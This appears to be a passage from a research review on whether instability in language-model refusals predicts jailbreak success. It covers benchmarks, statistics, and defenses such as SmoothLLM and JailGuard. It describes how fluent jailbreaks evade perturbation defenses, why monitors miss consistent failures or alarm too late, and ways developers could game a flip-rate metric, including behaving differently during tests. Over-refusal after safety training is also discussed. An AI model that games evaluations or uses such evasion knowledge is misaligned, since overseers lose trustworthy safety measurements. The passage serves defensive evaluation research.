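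Other researchers have measured instability under harmless changes, but not how easily the models can be jailbroken. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) compares a model's decisions on paraphrases of harmless prompts to study over-refusal. It points out that evaluations of jailbreak defenses usually ignore whether a defense makes these decisions less consistent. If some defenses do, a model could become harder to jailbreak and less stable at the same time. Larsen compared refusal and stability in four models but tested no attacks. Heverin tested two commercial models, and the typical request had an entropy of zero in both.

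There is also research that predicts attack success from repeated answers to prompts that already contain an attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each request has its own probability of failing on any one attempt, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. It follows that the expected share of requests that fail at least once in N attempts is

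1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and about 50 percent of requests fail within 100 attempts. If every request had exactly the same 1 percent chance, 63 percent would fail. So the variation between requests clearly matters for a model's risk under repeated attack. But the method learns this variation by attacking the model, which is what an early warning is supposed to make unnecessary.

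### How much the refusal rate leaves unexplained

An instability score would be most useful if ordinary refusal rates predicted jailbreak resistance poorly, and two recent benchmarks suggest that they often do. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), adding jailbreaks substantially changed the safety ranking of models. Llama models looked robust on direct requests, but attacks increased their failures at least several-fold. Claude models resisted attacks much better, and in some cases failed less often under attack than on direct requests.

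Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, with and without eleven single-message jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smallest models, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These last three may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

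Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests of any category, 1.56 percent, but the largest increase under attack, to 16.67 percent. Sexual content had the highest rate on plain requests, 20.31 percent, which fell to 17.67 percent under attack. Maple and colleagues conclude that safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks are related but separate properties. Safety on plain requests therefore leaves much about jailbreak resistance unexplained, but neither benchmark measured whether instability explains any of it.

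### What an adequate test would require

A researcher could add an instability measurement to a benchmark like this one by sending each model a set of plain requests many times and in several wordings before any attack, then calculating one instability score per model. The score would then have to predict success rates for attacks that the researcher had not used to choose or adjust it.

The attacks should also not have been tuned on the models in the test. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret and exclude any model that helped create them. They later discovered that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, and warn that this model's vulnerability may be overstated. The test also needs several attacks, because the rankings in Park and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that one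 attack can have many settings. It recommends reporting the gap between the best setting's success rate and the average, and the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds. Instability might predict the average success rate well but not how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

Next, the analysis has to control for the refusal rate on plain requests. If I is instability, A is attack success and C is the compliance rate on plain requests, the correlation between I and A after removing the influence of C is

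r(IA·C) = [r(IA) − r(IC) r(AC)] / √[(1 − r(IC)²)(1 − r(AC)²)].

Suppose instability has a correlation of 0.5 with attack success, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with compliance rate. After adjusting for compliance rate, the correlation between instability and attack success is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Despite the original correlation of 0.5, the instability score would add almost no information about attack success beyond the compliance rate.

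Models that comply with nearly everything are stable but easy to attack. A related problem arises in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026), which measures how much safety a model loses when someone disturbs its activations. A model that is already harmful has no safety to lose and scores near zero, so the paper interprets the score only together with the model's undisturbed behavior. A flip rate should be interpreted the same way.

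The fewer models a test includes, the stronger a correlation must be for the test to detect it reliably. A correlation r between two measurements on n models is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if |r|√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)] exceeds about 2, or somewhat more when n is small. The last column of the table gives roughly how strong the true correlation must be for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

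| Models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, but with only seven models the result was not significant (p = 0.12). With eleven models, the same correlation would have been significant. A study with as many models as Kadadekar's could detect a strong link between instability and jailbreak success but would probably miss a moderate one. A study with as many as Helm and colleagues' could detect both.

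These thresholds assume that the models are independent, but many aren't. Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, and that a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on another with the same base. Ten fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models would. If models from the same developer were very similar in both instability and vulnerability, 79 models might be only as informative as 40 independent ones, which would raise the threshold from 0.22 to 0.31. A good test would include models from many developers and check that the score still predicts vulnerability in a model family left out of the analysis.

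Measurement noise weakens correlations as well. If the true correlation is ρ, the expected correlation between two noisy measurements is about

ρ√(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities, meaning the correlations that each would have with an independent repeat of itself. With reliabilities of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. More runs per request would help, but it isn't clear how many are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that about three answers per prompt reveal most of the vulnerability it could observe. Angell and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 answers per request found many more failures, and the order of two models changed as the number of answers grew. Researchers could estimate the reliability by splitting the runs in half and comparing the two scores.

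Errors by the judge could create a correlation where none exists. If a judge tends to misread one model's cautious style as partial help, that model will seem both less stable and easier to jailbreak. Using different judges for instability and attack success would reduce this risk, and so would having people check a sample from every model. Jailbreak responses are especially hard to judge. On a set of responses labeled by people, Maple and colleagues' judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. It can't have been that inaccurate on the benchmark as a whole, where it marked 18.65 percent of answers unsafe. At those error rates, it would have marked more than a third. A judge's error rate on one set of responses is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, and the rate may also differ between models.

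Lastly, researchers should compare the instability score with simpler methods that use the same number of responses. Running 200 plain requests twenty times takes 4,000 responses per model, which is more than Helm and colleagues' entire set of 2,622 attack prompts. They identified most of the vulnerable models with fifty direct attacks. Instability would be worth measuring if it predicted the success of a new kind of attack better than results from older attacks did.

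Such a test is affordable. Twenty runs of 200 requests on each of 79 models would produce 316,000 responses, and Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on roughly 1.5 million responses in a related experiment on transferring defenses between models.

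## Does instability show which requests will fail, and in time?

Even if instability can't rank models, it might still show a tester which requests a particular model will fail on. Whether this helps depends on how failures vary across models and updates. A published list would be enough if every model failed on the same prompts, and no measurement would stay useful for long if a model's failures changed with every small update.

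### Where a model's weak spots lie

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues described earlier, models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same jailbreak prompts. Their failure rates had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. These correlations are corrected for sampling noise, so two identical models would score 1.

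The models that agreed at 0.984 had gone through safety training separately, with the same examples in a different order, so repeating the safety training barely changed the weak spots. Repeating the pretraining changed them more. Chang and colleagues tried to repeat one model's pretraining exactly, twice, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order, so the two repeats differed only in nondeterministic GPU arithmetic. The correlation between the resulting models was just 0.851. Tiny numerical differences rarely change a finished model's refusals, but over a whole training run they can apparently change which weak spots a model has.

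The pattern differs enough between pretraining runs that, 98 percent of the time, Chang and colleagues could identify a model's run among all 75 from its failure rates on 50 random prompts.

Testers therefore have to measure weak spots on the model that will be deployed, or at least on one from the same pretraining run. When a prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to another model from that run 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for a model from a new run on the same data and 58.7 percent for a model trained on different data. The ranking of attacks also changed more often between runs. When one jailbreak template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed in 2.2 percent of comparisons with a model from the same run and in 25.3 percent with a model from a new run on the same data.

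Still, the strongest jailbreaks work nearly as often on other models. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model and tried them on models trained on different data. The prompts succeeded 92 percent as often as they had on the first model. Testing a model with the prompts that most often get past another one therefore takes little work and is a fairly good way to find failures.

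These results are limited to models with at most a billion parameters and nearly the same post-training. The judge also missed many refusals, and a correction based on human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent. Two models from the same run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both and exaggerate their agreement. To check this, Chang and colleagues labeled 1,200 responses from four models themselves. With their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels.

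The experiment also shows a limit on what instability can predict. A score measured on a plain request is a single number, but an attacker can combine that request with many templates. Chang and colleagues estimated the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, then subtracted both from the failure rates. The remainder depended on the particular pairing of template and request. After this subtraction, the advantage of models from the same run over models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what distinguishes a model's weak spots from those of other models therefore depends on the pairings, which no score for the plain request can capture.

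Such a score could still predict which requests are easier to jailbreak on average. Chang and colleagues have nearly all the data needed to test this, since they also sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 1,240 plain harmful requests and published the judge's labels. Another researcher could measure how much the labels vary for each plain request, then check whether jailbreaks containing that request succeed more often than the plain request's compliance rate alone would predict.

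### Using disagreement to catch an attack

When a prompt arrives, some defenses alter it or answer it several times, and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of attack. The assumption is that jailbreaks are more brittle than ordinary prompts. A jailbreak may work only because a person or search program adjusted it until it got past the model, so changing a few characters could break it. A typing error seldom changes the answer to an ordinary question.

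Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built an early defense on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt.
2. Randomly change a small share of the characters in each copy.
3. Get the model's response to every copy and judge whether it is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the responses that agree with it.

If a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the vote blocks the attack with probability

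Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote blocks 99.4 percent of attempts. But the vote also magnifies weakness. Suppose a jailbreak works 70 percent of the time and changing characters makes no difference, so that α = 0.3. The model alone would stop it 30 percent of the time, and the vote stops it only 15 percent of the time.

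Robey and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama 2 against jailbreaks that append a machine-generated string to the request. With no defense, the jailbreaks succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Swapping characters in more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1 percent. Against fluent jailbreaks written by a second model, this defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

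The defense requires N times as many responses and makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. Robey and colleagues could avoid a similar loss on an instruction-following test by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote found no attack.

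*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement among a model's answers to decide which prompts to flag. The program makes eight altered versions of a prompt, sends them to the model and measures how similar each answer is to every other. It scales each answer's similarities to add up to 1, then compares these profiles using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If any two profiles differ by 0.02 or more, the program flags the prompt.

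In a simplified example with three answers, two are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both. The profiles are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the identical answers and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the third. The divergence is 0.19, so the program raises an alarm. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.9, the divergence would be 0.005 and the program would not raise an alarm. The program also flags any prompt whose eight answers are all refusals, since those answers would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

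On GPT-3.5, JailGuard caught 86.1 percent of 4,000 attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half prompt injections. It also flagged 830 of 6,000 ordinary prompts, or 13.8 percent. These figures probably overstate JailGuard's accuracy somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations and the threshold using 70 percent of the same data.

A false-alarm rate of 13.8 percent would be a serious problem in practice. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, 100,000 prompts would produce about 86 correct alarms and 13,800 false ones. The method also needs eight responses to check each prompt, although Zhang and colleagues found that four worked nearly as well.

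The choice of alteration also matters. JailGuard flagged 27.5 percent of ordinary prompts when it only replaced words with synonyms, which seems about as harmless as a change can be. Answers to ordinary prompts also vary with wording, so disagreement between answers is, on its own, weak evidence of an attack.

Another method is to keep the prompt unchanged and compare several answers to it. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* tested a simplified detector of this kind on small models. The detector found more of the harmful answers than a simple word-based classifier did, but its many false alarms made its precision consistently low. The problem was worse for models that seldom gave harmful answers, because normal variation between harmless answers obscured the signal. The experiment had very few harmful answers to learn from, with just four from Gemma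 in one analysis, so it provides little evidence about how well a better detector would do.

### When the attack isn't brittle

An attacker who knows about these defenses can look for prompts that still work after small changes. Robey and colleagues adapted an attack to their defense and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues tried to make JailGuard select the wrong text to alter most heavily, which lowered detection by at most 6 percentage points. Both teams were testing their own defenses, and each tried only one type of adaptation.

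Later results suggest that an attacker may not need to adapt. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources and all in fluent language, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four models refused every prompt without any defense. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the other two.

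| Defense | Granite 4.1 30B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 |
| Random character changes (SmoothLLM) | 49 | 38 |
| Masking 30 percent of the text and having the model restore it | 28 | 36 |
| Rewriting with the same meaning | 62.5 | 32 |

SmoothLLM gave no overall protection. The average attack success rate across the six models was 13.3 percent without it and 15.2 percent with it. The increase for Phi-4 was statistically significant taken alone (p ≈ 0.03), but Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons, so it could be chance. Masking didn't help Phi-4, but it halved the success rate on Granite. The Granite result is very unlikely to be chance, so some fluent jailbreaks stop working if enough of the text changes.

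*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed rewriting prompts because changing characters gave only moderate protection against fluent jailbreaks and made ordinary answers worse. But if a jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by setting up a role-play, a faithful paraphrase keeps the part that works. Pratap and colleagues found that the seven rewritten versions of a prompt tended to all succeed or all fail, which leaves little disagreement to detect.

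### Failures that never vary

Consistent failures are a problem for any measure of instability, whether a tester applies it to plain requests or to attacks. Suppose the model answers a request with probability p on each of k independent runs. The chance of seeing both a refusal and an answer is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A test that flags a request when the model answers it in some runs and refuses in others can miss the requests that most reliably get harmful answers. With ten independent runs, the chance of flagging a request is 99.8 percent if the model answers it half the time, 65 percent if it answers 90 percent of the time, and 9.6 percent if it answers 99 percent of the time. Once the model answers a harmful request more than half the time, the test becomes less likely to flag it as the rate rises.

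The next table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a whole test. A tester sends each of 1,000 harmful requests in ten harmless variations, flags the requests with at least one flip, and later attacks the model with all 1,000.

| Result over ten harmless variations | Requests | Fail under attack | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
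| Sometimes answered | 160 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Always refused | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 100 |

The test finds 60 of the 200 failures, and 37.5 percent of its alarms are correct. One plain test of each request would reveal the 40 that the model always answers. The 100 that it always refuses until someone attacks are much harder to find, and more runs wouldn't help if its refusals of the plain versions really are that stable. The system-prompt experiment on Llama-2-7B was an extreme case of this.

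Researchers have studied consistent failures more closely in factual question answering. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, near or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

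That result follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. Other methods struggled too, which is more surprising. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for one set of questions and tested it on a different set about science, where it scored 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.73 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. If the same pattern holds for refusals, which Tan and colleagues did not test, instability would miss a growing share of failures as models improve.

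A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved detection for all four models by also using a second model's activations. This method might work less well for jailbreaks, since 58.7 percent of the prompts that reliably got past one of Chang and colleagues' models also reliably got past models trained on different data. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because repeating the same wrong answer is a narrower condition than failing to refuse, and Chang and colleagues' models all had the same safety training.

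*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes a project that tried to detect jailbreaks with semantic entropy, calls this problem the "consistency confound". One of the project's hypotheses was that more than 80 percent of the attacks the method missed would produce nearly identical responses. Another was that detection would be worse on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than on smaller models, because stronger safety training makes responses more uniform.

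### Recognizing a failure and warning of it

Even a detector that recognizes every failure may do so too late. JailGuard can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but only after the model has answered several versions of the attack. Monitors that check a response as the model writes it have even less time, because they have to raise an alarm before the harmful part begins.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured how often monitors do this. They tested only one kind of failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. Repetition of this kind has a clear starting point, which makes the timing easy to check, but it isn't a safety failure. They sampled responses from Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ten to each of 3,630 prompts. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data so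 that it would raise an alarm on at most 5 percent of healthy responses.

The table compares four monitors. The AUROC column shows how well each monitor distinguishes finished responses with loops from healthy ones, using its lowest score across the three models. Among looping responses that triggered an alarm, the other columns give the share whose first alarm came before the loop began.

| Monitor | Lowest AUROC | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
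|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the response reaches the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alarm when the model is unusually certain of its recent tokens | 0.966 | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Alarms at random | 0.881 | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Linear classifier on the model's activations | 0.992 | 66% | 59% | 26% |

A rule that checks only length classifies the responses almost perfectly but never gives a warning. The random alarms also score well, because looping responses are longer and have more chances to trigger an alarm. An AUROC near 1 is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor can warn in time.

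The activation classifiers gave early warnings on two of the three models. Half of their first alarms came at least 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus and at least 137 tokens before it on Llama. On Mistral, the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had started. On prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the classifiers still caught almost every loop, but the share of early alarms fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral.

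The measure based on the model's certainty is the closest of the four to an instability score, and it did worse than random alarms. It detects when the model assigns very high probability to its next token, which happens only after the model has started repeating itself in a loop. Uncertainty about a refusal might appear earlier, since a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, but a monitor would then have only a few tokens in which to act.

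Pratap and colleagues tested a jailbreak monitor that had several chances to raise an alarm. They spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation and added up a harmfulness score after each turn. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of these, or 12.1 percent. It also raised an alarm in 15.1 percent of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak. Flagged conversations were therefore slightly less likely to end in a jailbreak than conversations overall, at 36.9 percent compared with 42.1 percent.

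This monitor scored the content of the conversation, so its failure doesn't rule out a warning based on how much the model's answers vary. To test such a warning, researchers could mark the first harmful token in each successful jailbreak, fix the false-alarm rate on separate prompts, and count only alarms raised before that token. To test a score measured on plain requests before deployment, they would need to record which requests it flags and then try attacks they had not used to develop it.

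## How the measure can be gamed

The evidence so far comes from models whose developers weren't trying to lower their flip rate. If customers or regulators began to treat a low flip rate as a sign of safety, developers would have a reason to lower it, and the rate could then stop predicting attacks. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

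A developer can lower the flip rate by widening a model's margins, which also makes attacks harder. But the flip rate also depends on the temperature, the server software and the choice of rewordings, all of which are much easier to change.

Choosing the model with the lowest flip rate undermines the measure less than changing a model to lower its flip rate. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest flip rate. If flip rate and attack success rate both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the released version's flip rate will on average be 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, and its attack success rate will be 0.93 below, half the improvement that the flip rate suggests. By contrast, a change to the server software can eliminate flips between repeated runs without making the model any harder to attack.

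In this invented example, a tester sends two models 1,000 harmful requests, each in ten published rewordings. Both models had ordinary safety training, but model B's developer also trained it on those ten rewordings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a flip, published rewordings | 100 | 100 |
| Requests with a flip, ten new rewordings | 110 | 310 |
| Successful attacks on the 100 unstable requests | 70 | 70 |
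| Successful attacks on the 900 stable requests | 45 | 270 |
| Attack success rate | 11.5% | 34% |

Both models have a flip rate of 10 percent on the published test, but attacks succeed about three times as often on model B. Within each model, the unstable requests are still the easiest to attack, so the score works for ranking one model's requests but not for comparing the two models. Testing with the new rewordings reveals the difference between them.

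At least five methods can lower a flip rate without improving the model's judgment about what is harmful. In the cases researchers have observed, they had goals other than improving the instability score.

| Method | Evidence | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic serving or a fixed seed | Observed to remove flips | Many sampled answers, or the logit gap |
| Training on known perturbations | Observed in a related form, with jailbreaks | New perturbations and adaptive attacks |
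| Refusing more borderline requests | Observed as a side effect of safety training | Similar harmless requests |
| Complying every time | Argued for only | The compliance rate |
| Behaving differently during tests | Argued for only | Requests that look like ordinary use |

### Deterministic serving

If an operator combines batch-invariant kernels with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, identical requests get identical answers. A test that only repeats requests then shows no flips, even though the model hasn't changed.

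Determinism doesn't stop a user who is willing to rephrase, because even a small change to the text can produce a different answer. If every new wording had an independent 2 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tried fifty wordings would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, since different wordings tend to fail on the same requests.

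*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic tests make models look safer than they are. If the greedy answer to a request is safe, a test that checks only that answer records no risk. But if each sampled answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a user who draws 16 answers has a 15 percent chance of getting at least one harmful one. The paper also argues that determinism helps attackers, because an attack that works once will work every time.

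They measure the hidden part of the risk with an illusion index,

I(k) = (R(k) − R_greedy)/R(k),

where R(k) is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in k samples and R_greedy is the share with a harmful greedy answer. The attack success rates in their main safety table come from simulations, so they illustrate the argument without testing it. The same is true of their claim that the index is higher for more capable models. But real measurements support the basic point. Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 samples per request, give an index of 0.98.

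Determinism is useful because it makes tests reproducible. If a label changes between two runs on an ordinary server, the tester can't tell whether a new model version or a different batch size caused the change. Thinking Machines found that determinism can also help training. In one reinforcement learning experiment, small numerical differences between the sampling and training software made the reward collapse partway through. Training was stable when the two gave identical results, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact reproducibility is essential for regression tests, forensic analysis and scientific audits.

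Much of the disagreement comes from treating arithmetic and sampling as a single choice. Batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic repeatable but still allow random sampling. On a server with these kernels, a tester could run a hundred seeds, measure how often the model complies, and replay any harmful answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues' objection is strongest against tests that check a single greedy answer, but reproducible tests don't have to be limited to one.

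The tester should choose the temperature and seeds for an instability score, and report both. If the operator allows only one fixed setting, the tester can still vary the wording of the prompts. A tester with access to the logits can also measure the gap between refusing and complying, which does not depend on the seed.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Some defenses for image classifiers have removed a warning sign without fixing the weakness. Many attacks on these classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The attack follows the gradient step by step until the label changes. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails even when a very small change to the image would cause a misclassification.

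Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on this effect. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some made the computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each type, for instance by replacing an operation that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They completely defeated six of the seven defenses and partly defeated the other. Their attacks reduced four of the classifiers to 0 percent accuracy.

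The two remaining defenses trained classifiers on adversarial images. With the better defense, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 47 percent under attack. But Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of image change gives only limited protection against others.

They also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses, which suggests the attack is getting stuck. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs don't identify every defense with hidden gradients, so passing the checklist proves little. An instability score could have the same problem if people started to treat a low score as proof of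 safety.

The comparison with instability has limits. Hidden gradients blocked the standard attacks, but deterministic serving doesn't stop an attacker from searching for a jailbreak. Some image defenses hid a weakness by adding randomness, which deterministic serving removes. Researchers could also settle whether an image defense worked because they had agreed on how far an attacker may change the image, but there is no agreed limit for jailbreaks.

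An automated attack is probably too weak to show that a model is safe if it fails on requests that yield harmful answers when they are simply repeated or randomly reworded the same number of times.

### Consistency training

Consistency training is the hardest case to judge because it directly reduces inconsistency and can also make jailbreaks fail. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and made several jailbreaks from each. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. They fine-tuned each model to respond to the jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request.

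They measured attack success on two sets of jailbreaks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They also measured how often the models answered harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 → 2.1 | 39.2 → 16.8 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
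| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 → 3.5 | 44.4 → 17.4 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 → 33.7 | 51.4 → 20.3 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 → 11.0 | 55.5 → 18.4 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 → 2.9 | 47.2 → 8.4 | 98.1 → 73.1 |

Attacks became much less successful on every model, but Gemini also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts after training. There were only 105 of these prompts, and Gemini is the only model whose confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. Irpan and colleagues note that milder training settings would have caused fewer unnecessary refusals but also improved safety less.

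A second version of the method trains the model's activations instead of its outputs. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations for the jailbreak and for the plain request, at the final tokens both prompts share. With this version, Gemini still answered 95.2 percent of the harmless prompts, but attack success on ClearHarm fell only to 52.2 percent.

Signal detection theory offers a rough way to check whether Gemini learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more cautious. Suppose the apparent harmfulness of requests follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, and the model refuses everything above some threshold. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

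d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused).

If the model only lowers its threshold for refusing, it resists more jailbreaks and refuses more harmless prompts, but d′ stays the same. Averaged over ClearHarm and WildguardTest, Gemini resisted 42.5 percent of jailbreaks before training and 94.3 percent after. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts, averaged over two sets, rose from 6.2 to 24.5 percent. d′ therefore rose from 1.35 to 2.27, so the gain probably isn't just extra caution. The version that trains activations raises d′ only to 1.49.

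These results don't show how well the gain carries over to new attacks, because the published rates combine kinds of jailbreak that the models had seen in training with kinds they hadn't.

### Training on the model's own answers

In May 2026, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argued that training on a fixed set of refusals teaches a model to memorize the form of the training prompts. In their on-policy version, the model writes its own answer to the jailbreak at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and scores each token of that answer. The penalty for token yₜ, given the tokens before it, is

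δₜ = log p_new(yₜ | jailbreak) − log p_old(yₜ | plain request).

If the model being trained gives "Sure" a probability of 90 percent after the jailbreak, and the frozen copy gives it 1 percent after the plain request, the penalty is the natural log of 90 (the ratio of the two probabilities), or about 4.5. Training lowers the average penalty, which makes openings like this less likely.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests with role-play or scenario jailbreaks, then tested them on different requests. They compared the on-policy version of this training with an offline version that uses fixed refusals, as Irpan and colleagues did. The first test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, and for the second they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 attempts per request. They also tested the models' general abilities, including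 mathematics.

| Model and training | Attack success, fixed jailbreaks | Attack success, adaptive attacker | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, offline | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, offline | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% |
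| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, offline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% |

After offline training, Qwen3-4B resisted every fixed jailbreak, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 16.9 percent of requests. The same kind of attacker had succeeded on 95 percent before training, so most of the improvement was real. However, scores on the fixed test were the same for this model and the on-policy version, which resisted every adaptive attack.

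Offline training made gpt-oss-20b resist every attack in both tests, but it could hardly solve math problems anymore. A damaged model can look both safe and stable, so a test of general ability has to accompany the flip rate.

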